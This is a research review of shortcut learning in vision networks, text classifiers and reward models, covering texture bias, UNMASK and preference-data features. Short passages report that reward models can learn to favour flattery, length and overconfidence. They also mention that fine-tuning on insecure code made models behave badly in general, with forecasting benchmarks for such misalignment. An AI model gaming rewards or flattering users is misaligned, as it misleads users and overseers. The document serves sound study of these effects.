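They first tested whether texture is easier for networks to learn. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many small S's. They trained some networks to name the large letter, which they treated as the shape, and others to name the small one, which they treated as the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time for the large letters. A general bias toward texture in convolutional networks would have produced the opposite result.

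Hermann and colleagues next examined *augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images so that a network sees more variety. The standard method cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. They suspected that this made shape less reliable, because a small crop may contain plenty of fur but only part of a dog. When they used crops from the centre of the image instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other networks they tried.

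Other changes added to the effect. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Random changes of colour | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
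| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network chose shape more often than texture, even though its training pictures had not been repainted. It was also 5.5 points less accurate than the first network on the ordinary test. A developer who chose the training recipe with the best score on that test would have ended up with a network strongly biased toward texture.

The training objective, meaning the task a network learns, had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR uses its own augmentations, and training with labels on the same augmentations produced a shape bias of 40.4%, so the augmentations probably accounted for most of the difference. Replacing convolution with attention, the central operation in Transformers,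 changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Networks with a texture bias also retained information about shape. Given the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in 66.2% of the conflicting images and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would have been right 6.25% of the time. Like BERT with subjects and objects, ResNet-50 represented the property people wanted it to use but seldom based its answers on it.

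Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. This is right if "the data" means the images that reach the network after cropping and colouring, but misleading if it means the photographs stored in ImageNet, which were the same in every row of the table. The crops, like the blue bands in the aeroplane pictures, appeared only in the prepared images.

### Removing cues instead of setting them in conflict

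All of these shape-bias scores measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. In an ordinary photograph the two cues agree, and a network might need one much more than the other without following it in a conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and raises three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built their test.

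- The texture pictures contained more than texture. Colours and pieces of outline came with them, so a "texture" answer might have depended on those.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape took up only part of it. Networks that add up local evidence would therefore receive more evidence for the texture.
- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

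Good evidence supports the objection about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background of the conflicting images but left it on the object. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as training on stylized images raises them. The networks had not been retrained, so the rise came entirely from the change to the test images. In their 2023 paper on availability, Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks increasingly classified by shape as the background texture faded.

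Many of the textures were also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

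Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue at a time. They altered 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories in four ways. They cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

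The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. The older ResNet-50 recipe used only basic augmentation, and the newer one used stronger augmentation and longer training. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
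| ResNet-50, older recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 trained with the older recipe kept 80% of its accuracy without much texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

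Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region, and they counted a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture. The other team would call the outline of each bottle local shape. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that relies on small-scale detail, and both suggest that ResNet-50 depends less than one might expect on an object's overall shape.

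The comparison between the two recipes is less open to this problem, because both networks had the same design and were tested in the same way. The newer recipe raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%. However, Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of its augmentations may resemble the shuffled images, so the network may have done better partly because it had trained on similar images. Better training also did not help every design, since EfficientNet retained only 24%.

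### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

If the design of a network determined which cues it used, the same network should use the same cues everywhere. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the older recipe on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and the score on unaltered images as 1:

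relative accuracy = (altered − guessing) / (original − guessing)

For example, if the accuracy of a network with ten classes falls from 90% to 50%, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

Networks trained on photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images depended most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Texture is arguably a core feature of such images, and few people would want a network to ignore it.

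Reliance on shape also varied between classes within ImageNet. A ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, but the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls. Someone who knew what these things look like could have guessed several of these classes before training.

This is the clearest evidence that the data affect which cues a network uses, because the design and the recipe stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how much each kind of network relies on texture. The smoothing filter may remove more useful information from an aerial view of crops than from a close photograph of a dog, and the test cannot separate that effect from heavier reliance on texture.

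### Replies to the suppression test

The same difficulty affects the main result on photographs. Burgert and colleagues' own measures show that the smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left less than a fifth of its shape. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy on the shuffled images simply because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture.

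Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the categories:

*J* = spread between categories / spread within categories

The damage done by an alteration is then

damage = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

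If *J* falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the damage is 0.25. They blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared blurs and warps that did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

However, the reversal may have come from the alterations themselves rather than the matching, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both kinds of alteration. At the one pair of settings they report in detail, four of the five networks did worse with blur than with warping even before any matching. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after warping. Blur also weakens outlines, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from lost shape. By one of their two measures of shape, the blurred images kept only 57% of the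 original structure.

Kim and colleagues reached a third answer by testing each cue with separate pictures. They collected 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They then made pictures that kept only the relevant cue. Their measure of a network's sensitivity to a cue was the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's full list of guesses. A correct label in second place, for example, counts as 1/2.

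texture preference = texture sensitivity / (texture sensitivity + shape sensitivity)

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the older conflicting images. But half of the categories were included because their texture is distinctive and half because their shape is, so the balanced score is little evidence of how much ResNet-50 uses texture on a typical photograph. Measuring sensitivity to shape and to texture separately avoids a flaw in the shape-bias ratio, which is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

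Other researchers still treat texture bias as established. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, describes it as a strong inductive bias of convolutional networks and presents a design that lowers ResNet-50's texture bias from 55.11% to 29.73%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance during training shifts networks from texture towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images lean more towards shape than ordinary classifiers do, though this varies a lot between objects. All three studies used images whose shape and texture conflict, so they cannot show whether networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

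### Models trained with language

CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape. Doshi and colleagues found a similar advantage for models trained with language in a test that requires using overall shape. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing would succeed in about 1% of pairs.

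| Model | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels or text | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained to match images and text | 77.8% |

The SigLIP model had the same basic Transformer design as the ViT-B/16 and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the difference must have come largely from their training, although they differed in both training data and objective. DINOv2's score suggests that language is not essential. Training on stylized images, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, had little or no effect on this measure. Doshi and colleagues suggest that such training may suppress texture without giving a network a much better grasp of shape.

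Chatbots that accept images still have trouble recognising objects from outlines alone. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on full-colour pictures and plain silhouettes of the same objects. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1's score fell from 79.0% to 49.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.2% to 23.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed, from 27.6% to 27.4%. Newer models have since replaced these. Baranwal and colleagues attribute the drops to dependence on texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every line inside the object. They also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, which they acknowledge may explain some of the errors.

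*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that instructions in the prompt could steer vision-language models towards shape or texture, though it was hard to reverse a model's usual preference completely. No single figure for texture bias would describe one of these models, because the result depends partly on the prompt.

### What someone could have found before training

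People could have known early on that local cues predicted ImageNet labels. Before deep learning, the best classifiers counted small image features and ignored their arrangement, and Brendel and Bethge note that these classifiers reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. A developer could have used them to test whether a network could do well without recognising whole objects. The results would have been reason enough to doubt the usual account, in which networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects such as cars. Anyone who looked through the tench photographs would also have seen the hands holding the fish.

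The direction of some effects was also predictable. Hermann and colleagues reasoned that random crops would make shape less reliable, then confirmed that networks trained without random crops used shape more. From the idea that a feature is more available when it covers more of an image, one could also have predicted that spreading texture over the background favours texture.

Predicting the strength of the dependence would have been much harder. The same photographs and the same ResNet-50 design produced shape biases from 19.5% to 62.2%, depending on how the researchers prepared the images and how long they trained the network. A forecaster would have needed the full training recipe and a theory precise enough to predict the shape bias from it, and none of these studies offers such a theory.

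Training and testing the network did not settle the matter either. The conflicting images became the standard test soon after 2018. If Burgert and colleagues are right, researchers mistook a dependence on local shape for a dependence on texture for almost seven years. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the older conclusion was closer to the truth, and Burgert and colleagues misread the networks. In both cases the researchers had full access to the trained networks and could run any test they liked, which is more than a person should need, according to the second view, to find out what a model uses.

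## How many of the regularities found by inspection do models go on to use?

In the research on texture, people trained networks first and then argued about what the networks had learned. A more direct test of the four views is to list regularities in the data before looking at any model, then check which ones a model trained on that data uses. A listed regularity that the model uses is a hit, a listed one that it doesn't use is a false alarm, and an unlisted one that it uses is a miss. The view that the clues were in the data predicts many hits and few misses, while the view that only a trained model shows what it uses predicts many false alarms.

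### How UNMASK finds and tests patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava designed their program, UNMASK, to do both parts of this test. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line might check whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or another word on a fixed list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges duplicates.

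The program then adds the labels and calculates an odds ratio for each pattern and label. The published rates for negation in MultiNLI hypotheses correspond to about these counts in a sample of 3,000 pairs:

| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negation in the hypothesis | 684 | 1,720 |

The odds of contradiction are 316 to 280 (1.13) with a negation and 684 to 1,720 (0.40) without one. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

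odds ratio = (316 / 280) / (684 / 1,720) ≈ 2.8

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that negation and contradiction were unrelated. UNMASK keeps patterns that have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tested. It first tests the patterns on 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%, because a coincidence in one part is unlikely to recur in the other. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 were distinct and worked as code. The program selected ten of these using a score that combines the odds ratio with how common and how reliable the pattern is.

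All of this happens before any classifier is trained. To test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK has GPT-4o make counterfactual edits, which remove the pattern but keep the correct label. In one hypothesis about Nepalese temples, GPT-4o replaced "neither", "nor" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

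### Which patterns the classifiers used

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the program to sentence pairs, film reviews and online comments. They tested BERT on all three and tested RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on two.

| Data | Classifier | Patterns tested | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
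| SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews) | BERT | 13 | 0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |

The MultiNLI results support the first view, but the figure of nine out of ten overstates that support. The ten patterns amount to about three separate regularities: three are versions of word overlap, six involve negations or absolute words such as "always", and one is a hypothesis much longer than its premise. Many examples fit several patterns, and GPT-4o usually removed those patterns together, so the effect measured for one may partly come from another. The program also tested only its ten highest-scoring patterns, so nobody knows how many of the other 162 the classifiers used.

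A person who checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs also found five that no longer clearly had their original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If an edit weakens a contradiction, even a perfect classifier should become less confident in that label. But RoBERTa's predictions on the same edits hardly changed for three of the contradiction patterns, so the larger drops in BERT's predictions for those three patterns are good evidence that BERT used them.

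The difference between the two classifiers supports the second view. Both were trained on the same MultiNLI data, so no odds ratio calculated from that data could have shown that BERT would use three patterns that RoBERTa would not. Someone who also knew about RoBERTa's pretraining might have expected it to rely less on simple word patterns, as the third view would suggest, but could hardly have predicted which three patterns only BERT would use.

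The odds ratio was also a poor guide to how much BERT relied on each pattern. Having more than two words in common had an odds ratio of only 3.5, but removing this overlap lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 15 points, the largest effect of any pattern. In the published figures for the ten patterns, the rank correlation between odds ratio and effect is −0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The rank correlation is 0.72 between effect and coverage, the share of examples with the associated label that contain the pattern. Ten overlapping patterns are too few to establish a rule, but common patterns give a network more examples to learn from.

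The pattern with the highest odds ratio on the list, 10, pairs a premise containing "always", "all" or "every" with a hypothesis containing "never", "none" or "no". Neither classifier passed the test for using it. A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee use, but this result, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign of that, is weak evidence for it. The published rates imply that the pattern occurred in only about six of the 1,500 examples in the second count, five of them contradictions. The edits covered 27 examples and lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that passed. With so few examples, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

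### Film reviews and toxic comments

The patterns in the film reviews were sentiment words such as "superb" and "worst". Their average odds ratio was about 5, slightly higher than that of the MultiNLI patterns, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are legitimate signs of the label.

BERT may still have used the words. An edited review must express the same opinion in another way, so BERT could have used whatever replaced them. When the researchers instead erased the information about these patterns from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. The 13 patterns are false alarms in the sense that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it probably did use words of that kind. The result comes from a single training run.

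CivilComments is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity. The dataset records eight such groups, and UNMASK's patterns included words for six of them (Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people, white people and LGBTQ people) but not for men or women. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight groups. Counting can therefore miss an important shortcut when stronger clues fill the top of the list.

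The patterns also helped correct the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the training comments into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on equal numbers from each. Accuracy on the group where BERT did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier research that relied on human labels for the groups. But the patterns' advantage over single words depended on the correction method. With a different method, accuracy was 69.3% using groups based on single words and 66.0% using UNMASK's groups.

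Of the patterns, derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect on both classifiers. These words are often part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that uses them is not necessarily relying on a shortcut. The edits show only that the classifiers had trouble recognising toxic comments without such words.

BERT and RoBERTa are old and small, and a more capable model might use fewer of these patterns or different ones. UNMASK can only express shortcuts as rules about words, lengths and counts, so it would miss one based on a subtle style of writing. It also tests only the patterns it has proposed, so the number of shortcuts it misses is unknown.

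### What people reward in chatbots' answers

Newer language models learn partly from preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In a common form of reward model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

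Pr(A preferred) = σ( score(A) − score(B) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model can raise this probability by using anything that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, including their length.

Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier findings that people tend to choose longer answers, and that training a chatbot on the resulting rewards greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. Anyone could count words before training, but they could not tell from the count how much longer the chatbot's answers would become. Removing the link between length and preference is not always right. In one experiment the paper describes, balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

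*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models' preferences for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, and suggests how each may come from the training data. For instance, jargon may have appeared more often in answers that people liked. These explanations are plausible, but they start from habits that researchers already knew reward models had.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, started from the data instead. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret the individual numbers.

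To make the differences readable, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. It had 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for any pair of answers. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to represent something specific, such as the use of emojis. For each feature, a language model described what five pairs with high values had in common. The researchers then tested each description on 300 other pairs and dropped it if it did not match the feature's values.

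They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

Pr(A preferred) = σ( α + β*z* + γℓ )

Here *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Including length prevents a feature from looking important just because it goes with longer answers. The table shows how many percentage points some features added to or took from an answer's chance of winning.

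| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Across seven datasets, a short list of features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The list therefore captured much, but not all, of what the reward model could learn. It also showed that preferences differed between datasets. People using LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

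Movva and colleagues warned of several habits that a model might learn from these preferences. They tested the one about refusals by training a reward model on LMArena's data. On a separate safety test, the model preferred the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. As with the edited horse photographs, this shows that the feature affected the model's choices.

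The other warnings have less support. Movva and colleagues thought that HH-RLHF might teach a model to avoid expressing uncertainty, which agrees with earlier reports of overconfidence in models trained on it. Their most original warning was that a reward model trained on the Community Alignment data might learn to penalize answers that mention sustainability, even where the topic is relevant. People in that dataset seem to have rejected such answers because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions. The researchers did not test whether a reward model learns this penalty.

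Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic words had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer. In the mathematics questions, a phrase offering to solve the problem step by step had an odds ratio of 22.7. In questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. Some of the patterns look accidental, such as a link between the names of Harry Potter's school houses and preferred answers. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so it is unknown how many of them reward models use.

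### "I hope it is correct"

Sparse autoencoders can also find links between prompts and answers without labels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one with 65,536 features, trained on the internal activity of a large language model. Running a text through the model and its autoencoder shows which features the text contains. The researchers looked for pairs of features that often occurred together but had dissimilar descriptions, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

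The first test used 990 ordinary texts and ten with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis. The method found the combinations, but a language model that read the texts and looked for correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

They then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to teach an open language model, Tülu 3, to follow instructions. Each example was a prompt with a model answer, not a comparison between answers. The method linked mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt with "hope" in the answer. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

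Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tülu 3 had learned this by writing new prompts that varied five features they had found in the training examples. Tülu 3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase for some programming problems that had these features but were not mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without this training, never used the phrase.

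Inspection clearly succeeded here, because the search led to a specific and unexpected prediction without using Tülu 3. But someone who read the records could have suspected the habit without a sparse autoencoder, as with the instructions to the crowdworkers. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tülu 3's developers had given to the model that wrote the answers, and they had mentioned it in their paper.

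### The problem of hindsight

The Tülu 3 result is more informative than UNMASK's results on MultiNLI, although it concerns only one phrase. Researchers had written about negation and word overlap in MultiNLI for years before GPT-4o was trained. GPT-4o may have been trained on their papers, so its proposals could reflect those papers rather than the 5,000 examples it was given. Hiding the labels does not prevent this. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, which also found overlap, negation and length, but that model is also recent enough to have been trained on text about them.

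They chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which patterns each model used. Finding known patterns is a sensible way to check that a new tool works, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool would have found them in 2017, when nobody knew about them.

People have the same problem. Someone who has read about the horse photographs will look for copyright tags in the next collection, and might believe they would have noticed the first one. A fair test needs a dataset whose shortcuts the forecaster does not know, and a list of every pattern the forecaster suspects, written before anyone sees the results. The list must be complete because someone who names 200 patterns and later reports only the three that a model used has shown little foresight.

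None of the studies of UNMASK, preference data or Tülu 3 published such a list before training. Some researchers did record what they had expected. Hermann and colleagues were right about the effect of enlarging the birds. McCoy and colleagues were wrong about the network that used grammatical trees, and DeGrave and colleagues were wrong about their second set of X-rays. These expectations appear in the same papers as the outcomes, and researchers may be more likely to mention some guesses than others.

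### How often suspicions turn out to be wrong

Two studies reported enough failures to give some idea of the false alarms. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked at encrypted internet traffic, where a classifier has to identify an app or a kind of malware without reading the content. They ranked the fields in the data packets by adjusted mutual information:

AMI = ( *I* − E[*I*] ) / ( max(*H*(field), *H*(label)) − E[*I*] )

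*I* measures how much the field reveals about the label, and E[*I*] is how much it would appear to reveal by chance. *H* measures how varied the values are. A score of 0 means the field reveals no more about the label than expected by chance, and 1 means the field and the label determine each other. A person then looked through the highest-ranked fields for those with no good reason to predict the label.

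Wang and colleagues next hid the suspicious fields from two kinds of classifier on six datasets. Replacing the addresses and port numbers with zeros lowered the accuracy of both classifiers on all six. The results for other fields were inconsistent. Hiding the window size, which depends on the quality of the network connection, raised the accuracy of one classifier on three of the datasets. A drop in accuracy shows only that the other fields could not fully replace the hidden one, so a classifier may also have used fields whose removal did not lower its accuracy. Earlier researchers had already been removing addresses from such data, so the clearest results were not new.

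He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested possible explanations for the scores given by three reward models. GPT-4o read pairs of answers and suggested features that might explain why the reward model had scored one higher. The method then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Even though GPT-4o knew which answer had scored higher, both edits changed the score in the expected direction for only 35–38% of its suggestions. Some of the failures may come from clumsy rewriting.

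He and colleagues also trained smaller language models on the suggestions that had passed and failed. The share of suggestions that passed both tests then rose to 38–48%. Training on evidence of a reward model's behavior therefore improved the guesses, as the second view implies, but more than half still failed at least one test.

### Forecasts before fine-tuning

Researchers have recently begun to treat forecasting as a task in itself, trying to predict from a new dataset how fine-tuning on it will change an existing language model's behaviour. The change may be surprising. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which studies when training a model on some values leads it to express others, mentions a 2025 finding that fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave badly in general.

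*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests such forecasts on datasets with hidden effects. Without changing the model's weights, its method averages the existing model's internal responses to the new data, adds that average to the model's activity as it answers questions, and measures how the answers change. In a task called Panda, the method predicted that a model would show the hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Searches of the data for keywords and for related meanings both predicted a rate of zero.

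The forecast gave the correct direction of the effect but greatly underestimated its size. Ordinary inspection missed the effect completely, which is the best evidence here that people cannot find some regularities by reading and counting. But the method detected it without training the new model. On two other models, the method took about 10% and 18% of the computing time of fine-tuning. The result supports the third view, since the method combines the data with information about the particular learner. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to measure, so the result does not show that the method would reveal an unsuspected effect.

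*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has the same limit. It introduces a benchmark for predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave broadly, and concludes that people can forecast many such failures from the data. Its experiments used datasets of 1,000 examples and known kinds of failure. It says that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide how training data is selected in practice, and leaves predicting unknown failures to future research.
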